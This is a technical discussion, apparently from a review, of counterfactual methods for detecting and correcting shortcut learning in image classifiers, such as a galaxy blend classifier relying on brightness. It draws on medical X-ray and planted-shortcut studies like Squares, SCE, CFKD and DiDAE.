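The variances of independent noise add, so noise at $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}=0.87$ times the original level must be added to the low-flux single galaxy to restore that level. The same rule gives the other values. The recipe assumes that the noise comes mainly from the sky. The added noise should also have the same correlation between neighbouring pixels as the original noise, because processing often introduces such correlation.

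The researcher should edit the images before any stretch or normalisation and then apply the same preprocessing as in training. If that preprocessing divides each image by its total flux, the test measures only the brightness information that remains, for instance in the noise.

### Staying within the training range

A classifier may respond erratically to images unlike those it was trained on. The four-image design needs bright single galaxies and faint pairs, which are rarest in the training data when brightness is a strong cue.

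The earlier illustration assumed equally bright galaxies and a spread of 0.3 magnitudes. If its low flux level is the average for isolated galaxies, the faint pair is 2.5 standard deviations fainter than the average blend, and only about 0.6 per cent of the blended training images are that faint.

A smaller step between the two brightness levels helps. If the researcher puts the levels 0.15 magnitudes either side of the midpoint between the classes, the high level has 1.32 times the flux of the low one, and about 4 per cent of the blended images are at least as faint as the faint pair. The brightness effect will probably be smaller too, so the test will need more images to measure it precisely.

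Control edits, such as mirroring the image or drawing new noise, change neither the flux nor the number of galaxies, so they show how much the logit varies for irrelevant reasons. If these edits typically move the logit by 0.5, a structure effect of 0.4 in a single set is weak evidence that the classifier relies on structure.

### Flux-matched replacements in an astronomy model

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* used flux matching to change structure in real survey images. The model, AION-1, learned general-purpose representations from more than 200 million astronomical observations. The researchers kept it fixed and trained a small network on its output to predict redshift. Predicting redshift is a regression task, where the output is a number, so the results don't show how a classifier that separates blended from isolated galaxies behaves.

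The model received an image and nine numbers for each galaxy. Eight were total fluxes in different bands, and the ninth measured dust in the Milky Way. The researchers left the numbers unchanged and replaced the image with either a compact blob (a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels) or a copy of the original blurred with a six-pixel Gaussian.

They matched the flux in each colour band inside the central crop that the model receives. For the typical galaxy, this crop contained 76 per cent of the red light in the full frame. Matching over the full frame would have made the compact blob 1.3 times as bright as intended for the typical galaxy, and at least 5.4 times as bright for one galaxy in 20. When they checked full-frame matching, $R^2$ changed by at most 0.022 in any group of galaxies, so the error would have mattered little here. But for a blend classifier that relies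 on flux, an unintended factor of 1.3 could change the label.

| Input | $R^2$ for redshift |
|---|---|
| Nine numbers and the original image | 0.931 |
| Nine numbers only | 0.869 |
| Nine numbers and the blurred image | 0.766 |
| Nine numbers and the compact blob | 0.556 |

Both replacements gave worse predictions than having no image, so the model was still using the misleading structure in the altered images rather than ignoring them and relying only on the nine numbers.

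The replacements also removed spiral arms, neighbours and much of the natural noise, so these averages alone don't show that the galaxy's size mattered. The way the loss varied with the galaxies' true extent is better evidence. The earlier comparison of five groups showed that the compact blob did the most harm to extended galaxies. The blur instead did the most harm to compact ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.540 for the most compact fifth of galaxies and 0.793 for the most extended fifth. This makes it even less likely that strange-looking images merely confused the model.

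The experiment covers only the structure half of the four-image design. A similar replacement would be a useful test of a blend classifier. If someone replaced each blended pair with a single galaxy of the same total flux and the classifier still labelled nearly all the new images "blended", it could hardly be relying on the second galaxy.

### Checking the method on classifiers with known bias

A large change in a classifier's output after a targeted edit may not mean that the classifier relies strongly on the edited cue. Medical researchers have checked whether it does by training several classifiers on data in which the cue predicts the label to different degrees.

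Weng and colleagues did so with FastDiME, their diffusion method for adding and removing shortcut cues, which they presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024. The method works as follows:

1. A diffusion model learns to generate images of the relevant kind, such as chest X-rays.
2. A separate network learns to recognise the suspected cue, such as a pacemaker.
3. The gradients of this network guide the diffusion model as it adds the cue to an image or removes it, while a mask limits the edit to a small area.
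4. The disease classifier under test receives the original and the edited image, and the researchers compare its confidence in the two.

The classifier under test takes no part in making the edit, so the edit can't exploit that classifier's weaknesses, as a free edit might.

For each of four datasets, Weng and colleagues built training sets in which 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the positive images contained the cue. In the 50 per cent sets, the cue gave no information about the label. They trained a classifier on each set and measured the mean absolute difference in confidence between original and edited images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

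| Dataset | Label | Cue | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| NIH (chest X-rays) | Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| ISIC (skin photographs) | Malignant lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| CelebA (faces) | Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The difference grew with the bias in all four datasets. AUROC measurements also confirmed that the most biased classifiers had learned the cue. The AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The most biased classifiers had an AUROC of 0.98 on test images with the same bias, but only 0.58 to 0.70 on balanced ones.

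However, the difference didn't fall to zero for the balanced classifiers. It was 0.12 for a classifier with no reason to use pacemakers and 0.13 for one with a very strong reason to use chest drains, so a single value is hard to interpret without a comparison on the same dataset.

The direction of the change helps distinguish a biased classifier from a balanced one. For the most biased CheXpert classifier, removing a pacemaker lowered the confidence by 0.40 on average and adding one raised it by 0.26. For the balanced classifier, both averages were within 0.02 of zero, so its individual changes mostly cancelled out. This is a good reason to keep the signs in the four-image test, where a brightness shortcut should raise the logit when the image gets brighter and lower it when the image gets dimmer.

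#### A cue that affects the whole image

Pacemakers and drains occupy a small part of an X-ray, whereas total flux is measured over the whole image. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested the direction of the X-ray beam, a cue more similar to brightness because it alters the appearance of the whole chest. The beam passes from back to front when the patient stands, and typically from front to back when they are lying down.

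The classifiers had to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Xing and colleagues created ten training sets with increasingly strong links between effusion and the back-to-front view. In the set with the strongest link, 81 per cent of back-to-front images showed effusion, compared with 0.6 per cent of front-to-back ones. They used their generator, RadCF, to change the view of each test image and counted how often this changed the classifier's prediction.

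This change rate rose from 11 per cent at the lowest level of bias to 47 per cent at the highest. Control edits, such as mirroring the image or slightly altering its colours, produced no such rise. The AUROC on unedited images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, and nobody could tell from a score in that range which cue a classifier was using.

The lowest level still had some bias, since 18 per cent of back-to-front images showed effusion, compared with 10 per cent of front-to-back ones. So the 11 per cent may include a little real reliance on the view as well as side effects of the edits.

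A change rate counts only the edits that move a prediction across the threshold. In the invented galaxy example, the change rate is 100 per cent for brightness and zero for structure, even though changing structure moves the logit by 0.4. Reporting the average change in the logit as well would show this effect.

### When the edit changes more than the cue

A generator learns from images that contain the same correlations as the classifier's training data, so it may change the correlated features together. Weng and colleagues warn that a generator used to remove a pacemaker might also remove signs of the disease. To reduce this risk, they trained the network that detects pacemakers on images of diseased patients only, so that it couldn't use signs of disease to predict whether a pacemaker was present.

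Xing and colleagues also measured side effects, using separate classifiers to check which features survived an edit. The effusion status still matched the original label in 73 per cent of images after RadCF changed the view, and in 83 per cent after it changed the patient's apparent age. Mistakes by the checking classifiers probably explain much of the mismatch, but the gap suggests that view edits disturbed the signs of effusion more than age edits did. Some of the changed predictions may therefore have been correct responses to a changed lung. This can't easily explain the rise from 11 to 47 per cent, because the same generator made the edits at every level of bias.

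The problem is more serious in *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) because the suspected cues were themselves diseases. RoentMod is a diffusion-based editor that adds a finding to a chest X-ray from a text prompt. Cooke and colleagues added one of six findings to normal X-rays and measured how four publicly available models changed their scores for the other five. They converted each score to a percentile among that model's scores for the whole dataset, because scores aren't directly comparable between models, and reported the median change.

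All four models changed their scores for findings that nobody had asked RoentMod to add. ElixrB, a foundation model for chest X-rays, raised its scores for pneumonia and oedema (fluid in the lungs) by 58 to 75 percentile points. Another foundation model, Ark+, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for other findings by 20 to 58 points.

Two radiologists checked 800 edited images without knowing the prompts. They judged about 93 per cent realistic, and the six findings used in the test were present in 89 to 99 per cent of the images that should have had them. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 92 per cent of images with added oedema and in 35 to 50 per cent of the images for each of the other findings, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in these images was often right.

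Cooke and colleagues therefore compared the models' scores with how often the radiologists had seen each combination. Their claim of shortcut learning depends on this comparison. They acknowledge that the edits may contain subtle changes no human reader would notice, and that the realism figures may be too high because the radiologists saw no real images for comparison.

Galaxy images are easier to edit precisely. The researcher can multiply pixels by a known number or add another galaxy using arithmetic, so they know exactly what changed and don't need a generator. If they do use one, they should measure the flux and count the sources in every edited image, as they would for free edits.

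### Removing the cue inside the network

A researcher can also remove the cue from the network's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass on, without changing the image. Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, did this for a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease in brain scans. The data came from 835 people at nine sites, 426 with the disease and 409 without. A classifier may benefit from recognising the site, as the pneumonia classifier did from recognising the hospital.

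Vigneshwaran and colleagues trained a causal generative model to estimate what the activations in the second-to-last layer would have been without information about the site. With the altered activations, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Removing information about the patient's sex changed the AUROC by only 0.004. They concluded that the classifier used the site, but not the patient's sex, as a shortcut.

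They measure the loss of performance, which depends on the test data as well as on the classifier. If a cue doesn't predict the label in the test data, removing it can't lower performance much, however strongly the classifier relies on it. This happened with the most biased pacemaker classifier of Weng and colleagues. On balanced test images, its AUROC was 0.58 before the edits and 0.63 after they reversed whether a pacemaker was present, even though its confidence changed by 0.36 on average. For galaxies, it is therefore better to report the change in the logit alongside any change in accuracy.

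The layer from which a cue is removed also matters. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, the researchers removed a galaxy's extent from the output of the first of twelve blocks of layers, so that a simple linear model could no longer predict it from that output. One layer later, a linear model could predict it almost perfectly again, because the network still held the information in another form. A cue removed from the second-to-last layer has less opportunity to return, because only one layer follows.

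The same study shows why finding a cue in part of the activations doesn't prove that the network uses that part. Switching off the attention head that best predicted extent, one of twelve parallel units in the first block, changed the $R^2$ for redshift by less than 0.002 in every group of galaxies. Similarly, a researcher can probably read total flux from the activations of any blend classifier, even one that relies entirely on structure, so they have to change the brightness and see whether the output changes.

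### Training on the edited images

If the test confirms a shortcut, the same edits can help to remove it. Xing and colleagues added X-rays with an edited view to the biased training data and kept the effusion labels. The classifier then met the unusual combinations of view and disease more often. They compared this with duplicating the rare combinations and with ordinary augmentation, meaning random crops, rotations, colour changes and erased patches. At the strongest bias, the results were:

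| Training data | Change rate when the view changes | AUROC on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Biased images only | 0.593 | 0.703 |
| With rare combinations duplicated | 0.468 | 0.734 |
| With ordinary augmentation | 0.655 | 0.714 |
| With counterfactual images | 0.115 | 0.712 |

Only the counterfactual images brought the change rate close to 0.070, the rate for a classifier trained at the lowest level of bias. The rate of 0.593 is uncertain because its standard deviation across the five training runs was 0.197. This variation probably explains why the earlier experiment gave 47 per cent at the same level of bias, but the fall to 0.115 is too large to attribute to it.

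A classifier could appear to improve just by learning to ignore the artefacts of one generator. Xing and colleagues therefore used one version of RadCF to make the training images and another to test the result. The two versions share a design and may make similar errors, so real images with unusual combinations of brightness and structure would be a stronger test.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a classifier on both real and edited X-rays. Its AUROC improved by 3 to 19 per cent on two datasets, and by 1 to 11 per cent for five of six findings on data from other hospitals. But each edited image had only one added finding, and the new classifier learned a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction, tending to underestimate a finding when another was present.

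For galaxies, the equivalent would be to add bright isolated galaxies and faint pairs to the training data. If all the added isolated galaxies were brighter than all the added pairs, the classifier could learn the reverse rule, that bright means isolated. Giving both classes the same distribution of total flux avoids this. The researcher can then repeat the four-image test with galaxies outside the training data, and should find a smaller brightness effect and a larger structure effect.

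### Naming the cue and isolating it

A targeted edit tests only a cue that someone has named in advance, so a small brightness effect doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as reliance on the noise level. The test should also use different galaxies from the ones that suggested the hypothesis, because a pattern in one small sample may be partly due to chance.

The edit must also change only the named cue, which is difficult for brightness. Doubling a galaxy's flux also doubles the value of its brightest pixel and makes the galaxy cover more visible pixels, because its faint outskirts rise above the noise. Replacing one galaxy with two equal, well-separated galaxies halves the peak brightness, even if the total flux stays the same.

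The signs of the effects can help distinguish these possibilities. If a classifier's logit depended only on the brightest pixel and rose by 3 whenever that pixel's value doubled, doubling the flux would raise the logit by 3, as with a total-flux shortcut. But replacing one galaxy with two at the same total flux would lower the logit by 3, because the peak halves. A classifier that relies only on total flux would show no structure effect.

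To test apparent size separately, the researcher can stretch a single galaxy over more pixels while keeping its total flux the same. This lowers the peak brightness, so a second version should keep the peak the same and let the total flux rise. If the logit stays the same in the first version and rises in the second, it depends on total flux, not size or peak brightness.

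## How well counterfactuals find shortcuts that were planted

To test whether counterfactuals give the right diagnosis, experimenters plant a shortcut by putting a misleading cue into the training data. They confirm that the classifier has learned the cue, then check whether the counterfactuals change it. An astronomer testing a real blending network can't check the diagnosis this way, because she doesn't know beforehand whether the network relies on total flux.

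In one such dataset, called Squares, the planted cue is the brightness of the background. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a small red square at a random position on a plain background, with some noise. The task is to tell dark squares from bright ones. Delzer and Bender made 1,000 training and validation images in which the background predicted the class 98 per cent of the time. Each of the two rare combinations of square and background had eight training images and two validation images.

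Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 on these data, and it classified 97.5 per cent of the validation images correctly. On test images in which all four combinations were equally common, its average group accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for the four combinations) was 51.1 per cent. Its worst-group accuracy, for the combination on which it did worst, was 1.8 per cent. They also plotted the network's answers over the whole range of both brightness values and found that the answers hardly depended on the square.

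### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, used Squares to test a diffusion method called the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). They argue that earlier methods aim too narrowly at realistic images and small changes. In their view, a poor image that reveals the feature a classifier uses is worth more than a good one that doesn't. They judge counterfactuals by three criteria from a 1993 work by Swartout and Moore on explaining expert systems:

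- Fidelity means that the edit reflects how the classifier really behaves. One measure is the non-adversarial rate, the share of successful edits that also change the prediction of a separately trained copy of the classifier.
- Understandability means that the edit changes few features. If $\Delta$ lists the changes in each feature, the score is $1-\text{avg}(|\Delta|)/\max(|\Delta|)$, where the average leaves out the largest change.
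- Sufficiency means that several edits of one image together reveal the different features that matter. The score for two edits is $1-\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)$, which is 0 if both change the same features in the same proportions and 1 if they change entirely different ones.

The second measure of fidelity, the dominant rate, is the most useful one for a brightness shortcut. It is the share of counterfactuals that change the dominant feature, divided by the share of cases in which that feature outweighs its rival. In Squares, the dominant feature is the background. A rate near 100 per cent means the edits change the background about as often as they should, and a rate near zero means they miss the shortcut.

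Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME. Weng and colleagues used FastDiME to add and remove pacemakers, but in this comparison the classifier under test guided FastDiME's edits. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 trained on Squares. The last column is the gain, the share of the classifier's errors that disappeared after retraining on corrected counterfactuals.

| Method | Searches that changed the class | Dominant rate | Gain |
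|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 7.4% | −3.3% |
| SCE | 100.0% | 103.9% | 93.4% |

Someone using DiME or FastDiME on this classifier would have had little chance of discovering that it relied on the background. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures to searches that get stuck where the classifier's output is flat or has a local minimum. ACE had a perfect non-adversarial rate and the best understandability score on Squares, but both scores describe only the 3.4 per cent of its searches that succeeded.

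#### Which parts of the method mattered

SCE has the same main parts as SCE-LITE-HQ: a generative model (in SCE, a diffusion model), a smoothed copy of the classifier, an L1 penalty with a mask, and a lock that stops the next counterfactual from repeating the last one. Bender and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and repeated the test on Squares.

| Part removed | Searches that changed the class | Dominant rate | Gain |
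|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 103.9% | 93.4% |
| Diffusion model | 48.5% | 55.1% | 32.8% |
| L1 penalty and mask | 100.0% | 25.8% | 68.7% |
| Smoothed copy | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lock | 98.0% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

Two of these results go against the settings recommended earlier for a brightness search. The search found the background much less often without a mask, even though masks can erase faint, widespread changes. This is probably because changing the background from dark to bright alters every background pixel by a large amount, so a threshold doesn't remove the change. The extra light in a galaxy's outskirts is much fainter, and a mask could erase it, so it makes sense to run the search on galaxies both with and without a mask and compare the total flux of the edits.

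On Squares, searches using the original classifier's gradients changed the class only 2 per cent of the time. Bender and colleagues did not test averaging those gradients over noisy images, which worked fairly well for SCE-LITE-HQ. If averaging fails too on a galaxy network, a smoothed copy may be the only practical option, and it would then be essential to check that the copy responds to brightness in the same way as the original.

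### Retraining as a test of the diagnosis

The gain in these tables comes from counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a way to correct a classifier with its own counterfactuals. It works as follows:

1. An explainer edits each training image until the classifier puts it in the other class.
2. A teacher, who can be a person or a model, compares the edited image with the original and judges whether the true class has changed.
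3. If the true class is still the same, the edit is a "false counterfactual". It joins the training data with the original's label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged dataset.
5. The explainer makes new counterfactuals for the validation images, and the teacher judges them. The share that the teacher accepts as real changes of class is the feedback accuracy. If it is still low, the process can start again.

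If a Squares classifier relies on the background, the explainer changes the classifier's answer for a dark square by changing the background and leaving the square dark. The teacher still labels the new image "dark". This image has a rare combination of square and background, so adding many like it to the training data weakens the correlation that created the shortcut. Delzer and Bender discard the true counterfactuals because these mostly have the common combinations and would strengthen the correlation again.

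When the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, feedback accuracy can guide the choice between versions of the classifier but ordinary validation accuracy can't, as the 97.5 per cent on Squares shows.

#### Results with generated counterexamples

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested CFKD with SCE as the explainer and a correlation of 0.96 between cue and label. For two balanced classes, a cue that is right 98 per cent of the time has this correlation (0.98 − 0.02). CFKD raised the average group accuracy from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent on Squares, and from 51.3 to 79.6 per cent on smiling and serious faces with a planted copyright tag.

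Two controls make it unlikely that these improvements came simply from having more images. In the first, adding images that a diffusion model had altered without regard to the classifier's weaknesses raised the accuracy on Squares only to 54.9 per cent. The second used a version of Squares with a correlation of 0.6 and replaced the teacher's judgements with random ones, and the retrained classifier did no better than chance. In the same version, a human teacher, a model trained on unbiased data and a program that checked where the image had changed all improved the classifier.

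CFKD also worked when the correlation was perfect and the training data contained no rare combinations, whereas most other correction methods need at least a few. For galaxies, this would be a training set in which every blended image is brighter than every isolated one.

An improvement after retraining shows that the counterfactuals revealed a real weakness in the classifier, but it doesn't prove that the weakness was reliance on the suspected cue. CFKD also improved classifiers trained with no planted correlation, which Bender and colleagues attribute partly to other, unknown cues. To identify the cue, one has to look at what changed in the false counterfactuals or repeat the four-image test after retraining. A failure to improve doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the explainer may have missed it.

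The effect of the explainer is clear from a comparison in which everything else in CFKD stayed the same:

| Dataset | Before CFKD | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, with copyright tag | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

The FastDiME result for Squares should be treated with caution. Its average group accuracy of 88.1 per cent corresponds to a gain of about 76 per cent, whereas Bender and colleagues, in the paper that introduced SCE, measured a gain of −3.3 per cent for the same explainer on Squares. The classifiers may have been trained differently, but with a disagreement this large, one run is weak evidence of how well FastDiME finds a brightness shortcut. The results for SCE are more consistent, with gains of 93.4 and 88.8 per cent.

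### Comparing ways to correct a shortcut

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other correction methods on five datasets. All the methods started from the same biased classifiers:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of class and cue.
- Group DRO trains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations with the largest errors.
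- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that represents the cue, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

Four of the datasets had a version in which a cue was right 98 per cent of the time. The fifth contained images of ovarian follicles, and its cue occurred naturally. Growing follicles have more layers of cells than primordial ones and tend to be larger, so a classifier can use size instead of counting layers. The table shows average and worst-group accuracy before correction, after CFKD, and after RR-ClArC, which usually came second.

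| Dataset | Cue | Before (average / worst) | CFKD | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 51.1 / 1.8 | 94.5 / 88.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 |
| Smiling faces | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3 / 7.3 | 79.6 / 51.2 | 68.7 / 32.6 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 / 38.2 | 79.1 / 52.1 | 74.5 / 55.8 |
| Camelyon17 | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 55.3 / 9.2 | 78.7 / 45.9 | 81.3 / 68.7 |
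| Follicles | Size | 72.5 / 48.1 | 83.9 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender also tested versions of the first four datasets in which one value of the cue was common in both classes and the other was rare in the second class. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine tests overall. Its clearest failure was on the second version of Camelyon17, where its average stayed at 75.4 per cent and its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. DFR did best there, with an average of 81.8 per cent.

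DFR and Group DRO improved Squares much less, to averages of 52.1 and 61.3 per cent, partly because the classifiers already got the few rare training images right, leaving little error to learn from. DFR normally uses images that the classifier hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender gave it part of the original training set so that every method had the same data. Their results probably understate what DFR can do with more data.

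#### What each correction costs

| Method | What people must supply | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | Cue labels for a balanced set | A few passes through a small set |
| Group DRO | Cue labels for all training and validation images | Often several hundred passes, up to two hours |
| P-ClArC | Cue labels for a representative sample | Usually one to two minutes per setting |
| RR-ClArC | Cue labels for a representative sample | Sometimes over 200 passes per setting, with many settings to try |
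| CFKD | A judgement on each counterfactual | The most of the five, including training a diffusion model |

CFKD doesn't necessarily need fewer human judgements than labelling the cue in each image. Delzer and Bender made four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images, whereas labelling takes one judgement per image. CFKD's advantage is that the teacher only has to recognise the true class and doesn't need to know what the cue is. In these experiments the teacher was a model trained on unbiased data, so its judgements were more consistent than a tired person's would be, and it gave CFKD information that the biased training set lacked.

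The cue labels were perfect in the main comparison, which gave the other methods an advantage too. To test more realistic labels, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps. It worked very well for background brightness. In the version of Squares with two rare combinations, 82 to 100 per cent of the labels in each group were correct. This is evidence against a general claim that heatmaps can't reveal a brightness cue.

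However, Delzer and Bender knew which cue to look for. They got the clearest groups from maps computed inside the network rather than over the pixels, and they drew the boundaries between groups by hand because automatic clustering almost never worked. They doubt that someone who didn't know about the cue could repeat this. SpRAy also found no usable groups for gender in the blond-hair data, where the maps often grouped by background colour. In Camelyon17, a black bar on a few images interfered with its detection of the colour cast.

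The shortage of rare images also made it hard to choose the best settings. With only two validation images for each rare combination, a poor version of the classifier can get both right by luck. For the follicles with SpRAy labels, Delzer and Bender found that choosing a version of RR-ClArC by validation accuracy was basically as arbitrary as choosing one at random.

The evidence for CFKD is less independent than the number of publications suggests. Sidney Bender helped develop both SCE and CFKD and is an author of all the planted-shortcut studies described here. CFKD's averages in the comparison also match those in the October 2025 paper on all five datasets, so both sets probably come from the same runs.

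### Editing along separate directions

Computing time is a serious obstacle to CFKD. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) measured a speed of about 0.02 counterfactuals per second for SCE on Squares. At that speed, 4,000 counterfactuals would take about 56 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Their own method, DiDAE, makes about 64 per second and would need about a minute.

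DiDAE is faster because it calculates each edit directly instead of searching for it. A pretrained encoder turns the image into an embedding $z$, and a dictionary splits the embedding into separate directions, each of which ideally represents one feature. A simple linear model with weights $w$ imitates the classifier's score. To reverse the score by changing only direction $v_k$, DiDAE adds

$$\delta=-2\,\frac{w^{\mathsf T}z}{w^{\mathsf T}v_k}\,v_k$$

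and a diffusion model decodes the result into an image. The new score is exactly the old one with the opposite sign.

This formula gives an edit for every direction that affects the score, however weakly. Suppose an isolated galaxy has a score of −2, one unit of brightness adds 4 to the score, and one unit of structure adds 0.5. DiDAE can change the score to +2 by adding one unit of brightness or eight units of structure. The existence of a brightness counterfactual therefore proves very little, but the small size of the brightness edit is evidence that the classifier relies on brightness. Comparing edit sizes requires comparable units, such as one standard deviation of each feature in the data.

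Bender and Morik tested DiDAE on Squares and on blond hair, again with a cue that was right 98 per cent of the time. Retraining with DiDAE's counterfactuals raised the average group accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 51.1 to 91.9 per cent on Squares, and from 74.3 to 78.3 per cent on blond hair. SCE did slightly better, with gains of 88.8 per cent on Squares and 23.4 per cent on blond hair, compared with 82.6 and 20.4 per cent for DiDAE.

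The Squares result doesn't show that DiDAE can discover a brightness shortcut unaided. Bender and Morik trained the encoder to predict four known quantities: the square's position in two directions, its brightness and the background's brightness. The encoder therefore represented the planted cue before any counterfactuals were generated for the classifier. One version of DiDAE then found the directions without labels, and its fourth direction clearly corresponded to the background, but it could do so because the encoder had learned to record background brightness. A galaxy encoder would need a similar test to confirm that it records total flux separately from structure.

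DiDAE also reduces the teacher's work. If the dictionary has 10 directions, a person can look at examples of each and decide once whether it changes the true class. With three classifiers and 100 counterfactuals per direction, judging every image would take 3,000 decisions. Judging by direction works only if each direction has a consistent meaning. A direction that brightened some galaxies and added neighbours to others would produce wrong labels.

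### How similar the planted cues are to total flux

Planting a watermark is a poor way to test whether an explainer can detect reliance on overall brightness. When Bender and colleagues used ACE as the explainer in CFKD, it corrected the copyright-tag shortcut almost as well as SCE did but left the Squares classifier unchanged. An explainer can therefore find a small, local cue and still miss one that covers most of the image. A coloured patch in a corner would be a poor test for the same reason.

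Squares is better because the background fills most of the image and largely determines the total light. But the square and the background occupy different pixels, so a mask can separate the cue from the true feature. In a galaxy image, the same light makes up the total flux and shows whether there is one object or two. The true feature in Squares is also a brightness, so the experiment doesn't test whether an explainer can tell extra light from an extra object.

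In this respect the colour cast in Camelyon17 is more like flux, since it covers the same tissue that contains the signs of cancer. In the SCE paper, Bender and colleagues simulated a case in which all the cancerous samples came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. The results were much weaker than on Squares. SCE changed the class in 53 per cent of attempts, with a dominant rate of 64.8 per cent and a gain of 22 per cent. The overlap between cue and true feature may not be the main reason for the difference, because recognising cancer is also much harder than recognising a bright square. Still, the 93 per cent gain on Squares is probably higher than we should expect for galaxies.

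The follicles are the closest match in another way, because nobody planted the cue and it is only moderately reliable. Of the 1,507 images, 776 show small primordial follicles and 459 show large growing ones, so classifying by size alone is right for 82 per cent of them, which is between the 65 and 89.5 per cent calculated earlier for a flux threshold on equal pairs. CFKD raised the worst-group accuracy from 48.1 to 66.7 per cent, while DFR reached 70.8. These differences are uncertain because there were only about 150 test images.

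Most planted cues are much stronger than this. With two equally common classes, a flux threshold that is 89.5 per cent accurate has a correlation of about 0.79 with the label, and one that is 65 per cent accurate has a correlation of 0.30. The correlation in the main experiments is 0.96. A network trained with a weaker cue benefits more from also learning structure. Its counterfactuals would probably mix brighter galaxies with added neighbours and be harder to interpret than those from a network that makes almost no use of the true feature.

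### The retraining loop for galaxies

In the invented example of 50 isolated galaxies, 46 counterfactuals only brightened the galaxy, three added a second source and one did neither. An astronomer would accept the three as blended and reject the other 47, so the feedback accuracy would be 6 per cent. The rejected images would join the training data with the label "isolated". Counterfactuals for blended images would supply faint pairs, which would keep the label "blended". Because each search stops just past the classifier's boundary, the new isolated galaxies would be only slightly brighter than the network's threshold, and retraining might only raise that threshold. If so, a second round of counterfactuals would again show single galaxies, but brighter ones. The final test should use unedited images, with equal numbers of faint isolated, bright isolated, faint blended and bright blended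 galaxies. If the network relied on flux and the retraining worked, accuracy should rise substantially for bright isolated galaxies and faint pairs. As a control, a second copy of the network should train on the same number of unedited reconstructions from the same generator, with their original labels, to show how much of the improvement comes from extra images alone.

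## Why a brighter counterfactual may not mean the classifier relies on brightness

If 46 of 50 counterfactuals only brighten the galaxy, the network may rely on total flux. But a network that also recognises pairs could produce the same result, and so could a generator that brightens galaxies whatever the classifier responds to.

### When either cue would be enough

If a network accepts either brightness or a second galaxy as a sign of blending, a search returns whichever change is smaller.

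For one galaxy, the label might change after either raising the flux by 30 per cent or adding a neighbour with half the galaxy's flux. If the neighbour has the same shape and doesn't overlap with the galaxy, the L2 distances of these edits are in the ratio 0.3 to 0.5, so the search chooses the smaller edit and brightens the galaxy. A fainter galaxy might need 80 per cent more flux, so the search adds the neighbour instead. The same network therefore seems to use brightness as a shortcut on one image and to recognise pairs on the other.

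Philosophers call an event causally overdetermined when two or more sufficient causes of it occur together. *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. If only one rock is taken away, the other still shatters the window, so removing one cause at a time would make it seem that neither mattered. For the network above, the label of a bright pair is overdetermined in this way.

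White and colleagues argue that a list of counterfactuals can't reveal overdetermination, because it doesn't show how the causes combine. Their method, CLEAR Image, adds an equation for this. They tested it on chest X-rays that showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs):

1. A GAN produces a healthy version of the X-ray.
2. The program divides both versions into the same segments.
3. It replaces up to four segments of the original with their healthy counterparts, in every combination, and records the classifier's output each time.
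4. It fits a logistic regression in which each segment has the value 1 if it comes from the original and 0 if it comes from the healthy version.

In one X-ray, the equation gave a logit of −4.9 when every segment was healthy, a probability of about 0.01. Restoring segment 9 alone added 11.7, which raised the logit to 6.8, above the 4.6 needed for a probability of 0.99. Restoring segment 11 alone also raised it above 4.6. White and colleagues found such overdetermination in 17 per cent of the X-rays, although the figure depends on the 0.99 threshold and on how the program draws the segments.

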